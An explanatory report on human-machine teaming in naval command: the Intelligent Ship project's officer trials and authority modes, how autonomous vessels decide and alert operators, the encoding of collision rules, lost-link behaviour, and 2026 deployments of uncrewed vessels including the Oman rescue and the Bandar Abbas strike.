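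Tate and Cooke conclude that designers should match the technique to the decision, so one ship could use several techniques. They suggest arranging arbitrators in layers. One might choose between two navigation agents, and a higher one might then rank the surviving proposals by whether the ship has enough power for them. The top arbitrator would manage the rest. Layers keep each comparison small, but they can lose good options. If the navigation arbitrator rejects a slightly slower route, the higher arbitrator never receives it, even if it was the only route that left enough power for a laser weapon.

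### The HAT manager

The evaluations in the second phase showed that somebody, or something, had to manage the team as a whole. Tate and Cooke propose a "HAT manager" (HAT stands for human-autonomy team), a further piece of software that would monitor the people, the agents and the situation. They give it seven functions, to which the examples here are additions:

- Functional distribution: dividing tasks between people and agents, for example by moving routine tracks from a busy officer to an agent.
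- Oversight and control: keeping people aware of what the agents are doing and able to control it.
- Coordination: handling timing, priorities, shared resources and conflicts, such as two agents that need the same radar.
- Cognitive enablement: helping people and agents make sense of a situation together, perhaps by placing two agents' predictions side by side.
- Adaptation: changing how the team behaves when circumstances change, as when a patrol turns into an attack.
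- Ethics: applying ethical and policy limits, such as a rule that a person must approve any shot.
- Trust calibration: giving people evidence of how reliable an agent is in the present situation.

TNO's social modules, which also coordinate work without doing the task itself, would cover several of these functions. The HAT manager is more ambitious and is still a proposal. Tate and Cooke describe its place in the design but report no test of it. It would also create a new dependency, because officers who doubt SYCOIEA could turn to the manager for evidence but would have nothing equivalent to consult if they doubted the manager. The manager could also wrongly judge an officer to be overloaded and take away a task that the officer was handling well.

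### Which decisions to automate

The third phase also produced a framework for deciding how much of a decision to give to software. Two of the project's suppliers, Decision Lab and DIEM Analytics, developed the framework, which has three categories. Broadly, in full automation the software makes the decision, in augmentation it shares the decision with a person, and in decision support it informs a person who makes the decision. The choice of category depends on factors such as the time available, the risk and the complexity of the decision.

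The team applied the framework to a difficult air-defence scenario by looking for "hot-spots", moments when the speed or complexity of a decision puts the whole command system under pressure. Launching a decoy at a confirmed missile would suit full automation, because the ship has seconds to act and a mistake wastes only a decoy. Deciding whether an unknown aircraft is an airliner belongs under decision support, because a mistake could kill everyone aboard and the crew may have several minutes to check. Allocating weapons against six incoming missiles falls between the two, because there are too many combinations for a person to compare, but an officer can choose from a shortlist.

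Parasuraman and colleagues' model sets a level of automation for each stage of a task, whereas this framework sets one for each decision as it arises, which is closer to how an air battle unfolds. But the hardest decisions in air defence are both urgent and dangerous to get wrong. If an unidentified object is 20 seconds away, the short time is a reason to automate the decision, but the risk is a reason to leave it to a person. The framework can be used to identify such moments in advance, but it has no formula for choosing between the two. Tate and Cooke ask for a clear policy on when levels change, and a navy would have to settle that policy before the ship sailed.

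### What the officers' trials found

The operators in the second phase were a small group of Dstl's Military Advisors, experienced naval officers attached to the laboratory. They took the roles of commanding officer, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer, and each used one to three agents. They worked in Dstl's Command Lab, a simulated operations room near Portsmouth. In the scenario, an enemy was blockading a busy strait and the Intelligent Ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information. The developers used the English Channel as the strait because they had good data and models for it.

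The fourth and final event compared two arrangements over five runs. In one, the agents worked separately and the officers carried information between them. In the other, ISAIN connected the agents so that they exchanged information directly. After each short episode, the officers filled in standard questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust. The team also analysed event logs, screen recordings and video.

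Connecting the agents appeared to make the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental effort. Tate and colleagues found these effects mainly in air defence and damage control, the two most urgent parts of the scenario. During planning and transit, however, connecting the agents appeared to lower the officers' situation awareness. This makes sense if people learn about a plan by making it, since an officer who passes the navigation agent's answer to the engine agent has to read it first.

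Trust also appeared to fall. Tate and colleagues refer to trust in the system, while Cooke and Tate refer to "propensity to trust", which the questionnaire measured with general statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". A lower score would mean that the officers had become warier of automation in general, rather than of this system in particular.

Frustration also varied between agents, from low to very high, probably because some agents were mature and others were new, and because developers had added screens late to several that they had designed to run without people. In the first two events, officers kept checking by voice that the system was doing what they had asked, since many background processes gave little confirmation. Tate and Cooke add that officers could not always tell whether an agent had no answer or was still calculating. The IT services company CGI built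 a dashboard to show the agents' activity, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final event, so officers never used it in the trial.

Another test used Red Mirror, renamed Blue Mirror, to predict the Intelligent Ship's own changes of course from what an enemy could see. Its predictions were right 50% to 90% of the time, depending on how precise they had to be. Following the COLREGs makes a ship predictable, which improves safety among merchant ships but is a disadvantage in battle.

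Cooke and Tate call the results "indicative", but even that may be too strong. The few officers had little training on the agents and never swapped roles, so the effect of an agent cannot be separated from the effect of the person using it. Cooke and Tate also contradict themselves about the order of the runs, stating in one passage that the officers used the separate agents first and in another that they used the connected agents first. If the connected runs came second, practice could explain why the officers felt less rushed, and if they came first, a lack of practice could explain the lower situation awareness.

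The evaluation also relied mainly on officers' ratings of their own experience. It did not establish whether the connected agents led to better decisions or fewer missiles hitting the ship, and Cooke and Tate recommend measuring such outcomes in future. It did not compare the system with a present-day operations room either, because the developers thought it unfair to compare new software with equipment the officers had years of training on. All the data came from simulations, which lacked the gaps and false echoes of a real radar. Tate and Cooke's 2024 paper, written at the end of the third phase, gives design lessons but no operator results from that phase, so there is less evidence for the improved, people-first design than for the design it replaced.

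### ACE and three ways to share control

Rolls-Royce used the project to study the narrower question of what an engineer needs to see when ACE has more or less authority. Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes the test, which simulated an 8,000-tonne destroyer with one gas turbine, four diesel generators and two electric motors. Either the gas turbine or the electric motors could drive the propellers.

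ACE takes in the mission's priorities, the health of each machine and what is currently running, and then works out the best combination of machinery. Suppose the ship is moving quietly on its electric motors when the captain orders full speed. ACE would plan to start the gas turbine, and what happens next depends on its mode:

- In "information only" mode, ACE makes the change and displays what it has done.
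- In "veto option available" mode, it waits for a set time and then makes the change unless the engineer objects.
- In "approval required" mode, it does nothing until the engineer agrees.

These correspond roughly to SARUMS levels 4, 3 and 2. In information-only mode, the officers found most of ACE's decisions logical and its screen clear. In the other two modes, they found that ACE gave them too little information to justify a veto or an approval, and that the information it did give took too long to interpret.

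The screen was the same in all three modes except for the extra buttons. This suggests that people need more explanation when they are given more authority. An engineer who is only kept informed can accept "gas turbine started", but one who has to approve the start will want to know why ACE rejected the alternatives, how much noise the turbine will make and what happens if they refuse. Adding an approval button to a finished system may not make it safer, because the person using it may have no basis for refusing.

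Mansor acknowledges having too few participants for statistical significance. The full ISAIN evaluations used information-only mode throughout, so the findings about vetoes and approvals come from tests of ACE by itself. The episodes lasted about fifteen minutes on average, too short to show how an engineer would supervise ACE through a quiet night.

### Decision aids at sea

In 2021, HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster tried SYCOIEA at sea during a NATO exercise off Scotland, together with Startle, a program that monitors the air picture. According to Janes, Startle gave operators live alerts and recommendations, while SYCOIEA evaluated threats and assigned weapons for a single ship or a whole force. MarineLink's *UK Royal Navy Tests AI at Sea to Counter Missile Threats* quotes Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, who said it was "truly impressive" to watch both programs work against a live supersonic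 missile. The trial is better evidence than a laboratory test could provide that the software runs on a real ship with real sensors, but the announcement includes no error rates and no comparison with a crew working unaided.

The US Navy has a planning aid called HaSPAT, which began with a visit to the cruiser USS Bunker Hill in 2019. *Decision making at machine speed* (European Security & Defence, 2023) describes how the program uses a built-in simulation to show a crew how its planned defences would perform, and checks that enough weapons would remain for self-defence. Unlike the officer with 35 seconds, the crew has time to question the program's advice because it uses the program before an attack.

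Most of the news from 2026 concerns plans and purchases. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that in February the head of the US Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said he was "not satisfied" with the service's progress on AI, although the navy was piloting decision-support tools. It also reported that the navy secretary had announced equipment that will collect data aboard ships to retrain AI models during operations. This could supply the realistic data that Intelligent Ship lacked, but an agent retrained during a deployment may no longer behave as it did when its operators learned its limits. In April, a US admiral said that AI in the navy's Maritime Operations Centers, its headquarters for directing fleets, would predict enemy actions and recommend courses of action. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) describes this plan but does not report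 a trial.

The British announcements are less directly about the operations room. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI-enabled mission support system deploys for U.K. defense ministry* that Thales has added AI to a system that prepares mission data for aircrew, and that versions of the system are installed on both British aircraft carriers. The Royal Navy has also bought software that combines data from drones and sensors, but it is for commandos, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *‘Faster than any adversary’*.

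### Language models in command

A large language model could in principle read orders, summarise reports and draft courses of action in ordinary English. KNOT already did a small part of this with a purpose-built model, because naval orders differ too much from normal prose for standard language software to handle.

Military organisations have moved quickly to acquire such models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of language models in military decisions, lists a June 2025 Pentagon contract with OpenAI to develop AI agents for uses that include intelligence and decision-making. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, for work with controlled unclassified information. That makes it a tool for office work rather than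 for an air battle, which depends on classified data. Outside the United States, *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChatBIT, a Chinese military model used on open-source intelligence, and a January 2024 NATO document on assessing the risks and opportunities of language models, but neither the model nor the document is specifically naval.

The research closest to an operations room also comes from other services. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army system that generates and simulates courses of action for commanders short of time, and reports benefits and practical constraints from early experiments. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, recruited volunteer military analysts for a study of models that run without a network connection.

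Working offline matters even more on a warship, which may have to stop transmitting to avoid detection. Greenbaum and Freschi, two US Navy lieutenants, argue in *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* that this limits the use of GenAI.mil at sea. They propose small language models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, that would run on the ship's own computers and search its technical manuals before answering. In their example, a sailor looking for the fault in a noisy coolant pump has time to check the answer against the manual. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick also wants shipboard AI to run locally, its limits to be clear, and the crew to be ready to work without it.

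## How an autonomous vessel decides and when it calls its operator

An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to question its software's advice. The software has to turn radar echoes and camera images into rudder and engine orders by itself, and alert an operator when it can't. Designers usually divide the work into six parts, and an error in one tends to spread to the parts that depend on it.

| Part | Input | Output | Usual failure |
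|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and fusion | Radar echoes, images, other ships' position reports | One list of detected objects | Misses a small boat, or lists one ship twice |
| Tracking and classification | That list, updated every few seconds | Each object's course, speed and type | Lags behind a turn, or confuses two ships that pass close together |
| Route and collision-avoidance planning | Tracks, charts, traffic rules | A heading and speed | Turns too late, or in a way that surprises the other ship |
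| Mission management | The operator's task and limits, the vessel's condition | The next goal, or a decision to abandon the task | Follows an order literally, with results the operator did not intend |
| Vehicle control | The heading and speed | Rudder and engine orders | The hull responds more slowly than the planner assumed, or machinery fails |
| Link to the operator | Status and alerts from the vessel, orders from the operator | A display ashore, new orders aboard | Delays messages, shows an old picture or drops out |

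### From sensors to tracks

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of sensor. Ordinary cameras give the most detail for the money but lose range in haze, rain and darkness, while thermal cameras can detect objects at night by their heat. S-band radar has a long range in bad weather, and X-band radar is better at detecting small objects. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is accurate to about two centimetres but only at fairly short range. Many ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Weather hardly affects AIS, but a crew can switch it off or send false reports.

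S-band radar can separate two objects only if their bearings differ by at least about 1° to 2.3°. At four nautical miles that is 130 to 300 metres, so two fishing boats 100 metres apart would appear as one echo. A camera might separate them on a clear day. Fusion software combines radar, camera and AIS data, and must work out whether an echo and an AIS position 200 metres apart belong to one ship or two.

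Engineers also need pictures of bad weather to train the detection software, and they make some by adding artificial haze to clear pictures. The usual formula is g = ft + A(1 − t), where f is the brightness of a point in the clear picture, A is the brightness of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through. If t is 0.2, the contrast between a grey hull and a grey sea falls to a fifth of its original value. Liu and colleagues note that most research on generating bad-weather images concerns roads, and they list better tests for restricted visibility among the field's open problems. Good results on artificial haze are therefore weak evidence of how well the software will work in real fog at sea.

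The tracker predicts where each object should be at the next radar sweep, compares this with the echo that arrives, and corrects its estimate of course and speed. The estimate lags when a ship turns because the first echoes after the turn look much like measurement error. How the vessel classifies an object affects what it does next, since a motor vessel normally has to keep clear of a sailing vessel or one that is fishing.

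### How much the operator delegates

In remote control, the operator steers from live images and the software only carries out orders. If the signal takes one second each way, a boat at 20 knots travels about 20 metres between the camera recording something and the operator's response arriving, even if the operator responds instantly.

In waypoint following, the operator marks points on a chart and the vessel steers from one to the next. This spares the operator a lot of steering, but waypoint following alone doesn't avoid other ships, so somebody has to watch for traffic.

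Under supervised autonomy, the vessel plans its own way around traffic while an operator watches and can intervene. Under mission-level delegation, the operator sets a goal and limits, such as "report ships entering this area and return with 20% of your fuel", and the vessel also chooses where to go and which ships to approach.

In RINA's *Autonomy as a capability multiplier*, Oliver Thompson, engineering director of the developer MarineAI, says mission tasking needs closer human supervision than collision avoidance, which he describes as a relatively bounded problem with established rules. He also warns of a "genie problem", in which the system follows the wording of an order but produces a result nobody expected. For example, a vessel told to keep a suspicious ship in view might follow it through a fishing fleet.

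### Eight minutes to closest approach

To judge whether another ship is a danger, the planner calculates how close the two will pass and when. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to the vessel, and **v** its velocity relative to the vessel. If neither changes course or speed, the time to closest approach and the distance at that time are:

t = −(**r**·**v**) / (**v**·**v**)

d = |**r** + **v**t|

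The dot means the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. A negative t means the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose the vessel is steering north at 20 knots. A contact four nautical miles north and one mile east of it is steering south at 10 knots. With the east component first, **r** is (1, 4) and **v** is (0, −30), because the ships are closing at 30 knots. Then **r**·**v** is −120 and **v**·**v** is 900, so t is 120/900 of an hour, or eight minutes. By then the ships have closed the four-mile north-south gap, and d is the remaining one mile from east to west.

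The answer is only as good as the track. If the contact's true course is 15° further towards the vessel than the tracker estimates, the ships will pass about 0.65 miles apart. A mile may also be less than the operator's orders allow, in which case the software raises an alert. With some plausible times for each step, the eight minutes could go like this:

| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
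| Software confirms the track and raises an alert | 20 s | 7 min 40 s |
| Alert crosses the link | 5 s | 7 min 35 s |
| Operator notices it and opens the right display | 15 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Operator reads the scene | 2 min | 5 min 20 s |
| Operator chooses a turn | 30 s | 4 min 50 s |
| Order crosses the link | 5 s | 4 min 45 s |
| Vessel settles on its new heading | 45 s | 4 min |

An immediate 30° turn to port would have made the ships pass about 2.3 miles apart. The same turn four minutes later would reduce that to about 1.6 miles, which is still comfortable. But the sensors might not detect a small boat until it was two miles ahead instead of four. The operator's turn would then take effect just as the two vessels passed each other, so the autonomous vessel has to be able to avoid such a boat by itself.

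Link delay accounts for only ten seconds of the four minutes, so a faster connection would help much less than a display that let the operator understand the scene in one minute instead of two. Link delay matters far more in remote control, where it affects every correction.

Takeover times measured in cars are a poor guide to how long a remote operator needs, because a driver is already at the scene and the operator has to reconstruct it from a screen. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments with drivers, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It classes situations with at least 15 seconds to a collision as low urgency. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one person to oversee several ships on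 long ocean passages, so the operator may also have to work out which ship is in trouble.

### When to call

*Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjortoft and Rødseth, 2020) proposes a way to specify how the operator and the automation share the work. An operational envelope sets out the conditions a vessel is designed for and what the automation and the people each have to do in them. The paper requires the interface to give the operator enough time to understand the situation and then act correctly.

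In the example, the vessel must therefore call while more than four minutes remain, with some margin for a slow reply. Designers might also program the vessel to call when visibility drops below a limit, two sensors disagree, another ship ignores the traffic rules, or the planner can't find a safe path. In each case the vessel needs a safe action to take while it waits, because the operator may be busy or the alert may not arrive.

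Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose basing approvals on the envelope too. Current guidelines tie approval to a ship's particular operation and area, so moving it elsewhere may require an expensive new approval. An envelope stated as a set of conditions could still apply in the new area, which would suit a navy that cannot know in advance where it will send its vessels.

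### Putting the COLREGs into code

The COLREGs were written for people. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), a design for collision-avoidance software, notes that the rules contain few numbers. Rule 8, for instance, requires a manoeuvre to be easy to observe and made in ample time. A programmer has to replace "ample" with a number of minutes, but the right number differs between a harbour and the open ocean.

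Other ships must also be able to recognise a manoeuvre. According to *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), an avoiding turn has to be large enough to make the vessel's intentions clear, and such turns usually take extra time and fuel. Software that only minimises fuel use would tend to make a series of small corrections that another ship's officer might not notice.

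Even classifying an encounter takes judgement. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) covers six of the 41 COLREGs rules. It defines ships as head-on when their courses are opposite or nearly opposite and there is a risk of collision, and as crossing when their headings are at right angles. In a crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way. Ships also meet at angles such as 50° or 140°, which fit neither definition, and software must classify those encounters too.

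The eight-minute example is awkward for the same reason. The courses are exactly opposite, but the contact is about 14° off the starboard bow and will pass a mile away. If programmers count anything over half a mile as safe, the software does nothing. If they set the limit at 1.5 miles, it may classify the encounter as head-on. The head-on rule requires each ship to turn to starboard, which here means turning across the contact's path. If the contact's crew see no danger and hold their course, an immediate 21° turn would put the two ships on a collision course. A 30° turn would leave less than half a mile between them, and a turn of about 60° would be needed to pass well clear, at 1.9 miles.

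A good planner would calculate those outcomes before turning. It would then have to choose between a very large turn to starboard, a turn to port that the head-on rule does not provide for, and no turn at all. A human officer might judge that there is no risk of collision, hold course and keep watching. But that judgement depends on factors such as the size of the other ship and how steadily it is steering.

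Researchers have made the rules more exact by writing them in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) uses an operator G to state that a condition is true at every future step. A rule can then require that whenever an encounter persists, the vessel makes the right manoeuvre within a set time. That time is t_react + 2t_maneuver, where t_react is how long a human operator would need to decide that the encounter is persisting. With two minutes for t_react and 45 seconds for t_maneuver, the total is three and a half minutes.

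*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses similar rules to search for traffic situations in which the software breaks them, a process called falsification. *Staying on Spec* (2026) is about checking compliance in real time. It calculates every position the other ship could reach instead of assuming a single future path.

This lets engineers test compliance, but only against the version of the rules they wrote down. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance* leaves the safe-speed rule out of its rulebook because the modelled vessel's dynamics already guarantee a safe speed. On a real vessel, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic and sea state, which makes it one of the harder judgements in the COLREGs. *Staying on Spec* defines each encounter for two vessels. With three, the rules may require a vessel to hold its course for one ship and turn for another.

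Another method, fuzzy logic, keeps some of the vagueness by working with degrees instead of yes or no. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes software that uses it to combine distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid", with a confidence level. An operator can understand this advice quickly, but it still depends on numbers that somebody chose.

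The same review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. People don't apply the rules perfectly either, and software that always turned in time could prevent some accidents. But the analysis cannot show how many, because it doesn't count the encounters that officers resolved using their judgement.

Some hazards depend more on what a scene means than on where the ships are. For example, a flag on a small boat may mark a diver in the water. *Foundation models on the bridge* applies vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to such hazards and to choosing a safe manoeuvre. The shipbuilder HD Hyundai also plans a naval vessel that would use generative AI to interpret its surroundings and adjust its course without human control, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *HD Hyundai, Anduril join forces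 to co-develop maritime drone for U.S. Navy* (2025). Such models might help with cases no rule covers, but engineers would find them much harder to check than a rule in temporal logic.

### When the link fails

A vessel usually detects a lost link by listening for a regular signal from its control station. If the signal comes every five seconds and the software waits for three to go missing, a boat at 20 knots will travel about 150 metres before it reacts. A longer wait reduces false alarms from waves blocking the antenna, but it also means the vessel spends more time relying on an operator it has lost contact with.

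The vessel then has four basic options:

- **Continue** with the task. This suits a survey in empty water, but nobody can correct a mistake or cancel the task if the situation changes.
- **Hold** position or circle nearby, so that the operator knows where to look. Holding uses fuel and can obstruct a busy channel.
- **Return** to an agreed point. This may restore the link if distance caused the failure, but the vessel has to cross any traffic on the way.
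- **Stop** the engines. This is the simplest option and often the safest for a small boat in open water, but wind and current could carry it ashore or into a shipping lane.

A sensible plan for a lost link may combine several responses. A patrol boat might continue for ten minutes, hold for an hour and then return, with different times for a harbour. Collision avoidance has to keep running throughout, because the traffic rules, including the legal duty to keep a lookout, still apply.

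*PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023) lists the standard software services that the US Navy has in mind for its uncrewed vessels. These services include hovering, drifting, keeping station and following a racetrack-shaped circuit. A lost-link plan can be built from them, but the commander still has to choose among them for each mission.

In wartime, if a vessel always returns when it loses its link, an enemy can end its patrol by jamming the signal, then follow it back to the ship that launched it. Jamming achieves less against a vessel that always continues, but that vessel may keep following orders its commander is trying to withdraw. The operator needs to know the lost-link plan as well as the vessel's last position, because together they give the best estimate of where it is now.

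### Authority before a dive

RTI, which sells communications software for UUVs, notes that the vehicles lose communications as they submerge. Only a slow acoustic link remains, so a vehicle has to receive any permission it may need before launch or operate without it.

That permission has to be more specific than an order to a crewed submarine. An order to search for mines might allow the vehicle to leave its planned lane by up to 200 metres, inspect no more than ten objects, and use active sonar only below a certain depth. It would also set a battery reserve, a time to surface, and the conditions for ending the search early. Without the limit on inspections, the vehicle might use its whole battery inspecting the first field of boulders it found.

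Thompson's genie problem is worse underwater because the operator cannot see the odd behaviour and correct it. A vehicle ordered to finish a search as quickly as possible might go so fast that the noise of its movement spoils the sonar recording, and the operator would find out only hours later. Planners can look for such results by running the order through a simulator first, but they will find only the problems that its designers included.

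MarineAI and the boatbuilder ZeroUSV are working on a partial remedy. With British government funding, they plan to use uncrewed surface vessels and acoustic equipment to keep in covert contact with underwater vehicles, according to RINA. The system avoids links that carry a lot of data or that an enemy could easily detect. Such a link could be enough to switch a vehicle from one approved plan to another, so commanders would still have to write every plan before launch but could choose among them later.

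### One firm's hull and another's software

Navies increasingly buy a vessel from one company and its autonomy from another. Wilhelm describes the older practice, in which engineers built a separate solution for every combination of vehicle, payload and control system. Four vehicles, five payloads and three control systems could produce 60 combinations. If each component used a common interface, engineers would need only 12 connections.

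The US Navy's common interface is the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), which covers both surface and underwater vehicles. It groups software services by function, such as manoeuvring, engineering, situation awareness and mission management. The services exchange data over a shared bus. For example, a navigation program publishes the vessel's position on the bus, and every program that uses the position receives it. As with Intelligent Ship's ISAIN network, engineers can then replace one program without changing the rest if the new one follows the standard.

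Wilhelm also says that UMAA is not "plug and play" and that making services work together takes further engineering. The interface can carry an order for a 30° turn, but a heavy hull will still turn more slowly than a light one. If a planner assumes that the turn in the worked example takes 45 seconds and a new hull takes two minutes, the vessel will start its avoiding turns too late. Engineers have to measure each hull's behaviour and adjust the software to match.

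UMAA covers only the vessel. The Navy has a separate project, the Common Control System, for the operator's controls. This separation lets one console work with several kinds of vessel, but alerts must keep their meaning as they pass between the two systems. If the vessel's software reports "path blocked" and the console shows only a general navigation warning, the operator loses time finding out what is wrong.

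MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, calls the UMAA standard "both a solution and a challenge" for small vessels. Its paper *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* presents an adapter that connects cheap open-source controllers to UMAA equipment.

The way the Navy buys equipment has also slowed work on shared software. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, interviewed more than 200 officials for *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). It found that buying one platform at a time could hide how many vessels needed the same sensors or software. The findings date from March 2025, and the Navy has since put its robotic systems under a single acquisition office.

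Developers are more optimistic about moving software between ships. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seeks Foreign Customers for LAVA Autonomy Platform Featured on MUSV Ships* (2026) reports that Leidos has tested its LAVA autonomy software on ten ships and that a Leidos vice-president is confident it would work on any hull. The tests are reasonable evidence that the software can be moved, but Leidos gives no figures for the work each move took. Leidos is also combining LAVA with Havoc's software for coordinating several vessels. Havoc's chief executive expects this to cut integration from months to weeks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, Havoc Partner to Advance Maritime Autonomy* (2026). The companies planned a demonstration for the last quarter of 2026.

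### Recent sea tests

The largest recent test was a US Navy competition for medium-sized USVs. Seven companies completed sea trials that tested whether their vessels could understand their surroundings, manoeuvre without an operator and stay out for long periods. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Military Times, 2026) reports that three of them won orders for ten vessels each, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The Navy had asked for a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load, which means running for about 100 hours without an engineer aboard. For the next phase, it dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea to keep more companies in the competition.

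In October 2026, HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril demonstrated a 368-ton former US Navy ship off Long Beach, California. HD Hyundai's VAone software handled navigation, monitored the engines and responded to faults and damage, while Anduril's Lattice managed the mission. The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai demonstrates autonomous USV technology in US* (2026) reports that the ship changed missions, sailed in formation and dealt with engine failures over three and a half hours, while visitors watched from a control centre ashore. The companies claim the demonstration showed a fully unmanned vessel making its own decisions in realistic conditions. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) also bases its account of the results on the companies' statement. The companies launched a new 600-ton vessel in November, and The Korea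 Times' *HD Hyundai launches autonomous vessel developed with Anduril* (2026) says trials off South Korea will precede further tests in the United States in early 2027.

Some evidence also comes from a customer. The shipbuilder HII delivered two small Watcher boats for the US Marine Corps in December 2025, and government teams led some of the tests. According to Naval Today's *HII's Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said the boats had shown they were suited to travelling hundreds of miles alone, waiting in an assigned area and then sprinting to intercept an uncooperative vessel. An intercept tests the planner more than an ordinary passage does, because the boat has to approach another vessel without hitting it.

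None of these accounts includes how often an operator intervened, how close the vessels came to other traffic or how often they raised a false alarm. Test boats collided during US Navy trials in 2025, so those figures would be more useful to a commander than the length of a demonstration. A vessel that needed two interventions in 100 hours would require a very different watch ashore from one that needed forty.

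## Uncrewed vessels deployed with crewed forces

In 2026 the US military used uncrewed vessels to rescue aircrew, attack a port and clear mines, and it practised with them in two large exercises. These were harder tests than company demonstrations, but public accounts describe what the vessels did in much more detail than how people and software shared the work.

| Deployment in 2026 | Who ran it | Where the operators were | Operators' role and degree of autonomy |
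|---|---|---|---|
| Mine clearance, Strait of Hormuz, from April | US Navy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| BALTOPS exercise, June | Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 | Operations centre in Gdynia, Poland | Plotted the boat's course and watched it follow the course |
| Rescue off Oman, June | Task Force 59 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Strike on Bandar Abbas, July | US Central Command, reportedly not the Navy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
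| RIMPAC exercise, July | Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 | Operations centre on Kauai, Hawaii | Took control after launch; accounts differ on how much the software did |
| Theodore Roosevelt carrier group, from autumn | US Navy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Task Force 59 and the Oman rescue

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 to bring uncrewed systems and AI into the everyday work of its 5th Fleet, whose area covers about 2.5 million square miles around the Middle East. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication, the task force has tested, upgraded or operated more than 23 systems.

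Much of the task force's early work was surveillance. In a 2023 operation around the Arabian Peninsula, seven of the fleet's task forces combined 12 different uncrewed platforms with crewed ships and aircraft, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the region. CENTCOM also released a picture of two Iranian patrol boats taken by a small USV's camera in the Strait of Hormuz. The USV serves as a remote lookout, and people decide whether its pictures justify sending a ship. The task force has its headquarters in Bahrain, but public accounts rarely give the location of a particular boat's operators or describe how much of the steering they did.

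An uncrewed vessel used as a lookout has nobody aboard to prevent its capture. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took one of the fleet's sail-powered USVs in tow and released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

The task force began operating a faster boat, the 24-foot Corsair, in March 2026. Its maker, Saronic, says it can carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles. At about 3 a.m. on 9 June, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman with two people aboard. According to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026), a Corsair reached them roughly two hours later. It carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. DefenseScoop (2026) called this the US military's first publicised use of an autonomous surface vessel to find and retrieve downed aircrew in real warfare.

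A CENTCOM spokesman said commanders chose the Corsair for its "proximity and capability", according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The boat can reach about 35 knots, so it could cover at most about 70 nautical miles in two hours. It also let the helicopter pick up the crew outside an area exposed to Iranian fire.

The same spokesman said Task Force 59 "operated" the boat, which could mean that someone steered it by video or gave it a position and watched. gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* reports that a Corsair can work either way and that details of the recovery are limited. It would be sensible to let the software handle the fast transit and have a person control the last hundred metres, because a moving hull can easily injure someone in the water. With nobody aboard to pull them in, the survivors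 had to climb onto the boat themselves. The rescue is good evidence that a USV can help people who are conscious and able to move, but an unconscious pilot would still have needed a crew.

### The strike at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives hit the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) describes the attack as the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat and claims the strikes reduced Iran's ability to attack merchant ships. The video shows a boat approaching a pier with a gantry that appears to hold a small submarine, but it ends before any damage is visible.

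According to The Aviationist (2026), a US defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had conducted the attack directly, without the Navy or Task Force 59. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) instead credits the task force, which had operated Corsairs in the region since March, and adds that the boats approached from different directions "under autonomous control". CENTCOM's description of the strike supports neither detail. The official's account is the better evidence on who was in charge, although it comes from one unnamed person. There is no comparably good evidence on how much the boats did by themselves.

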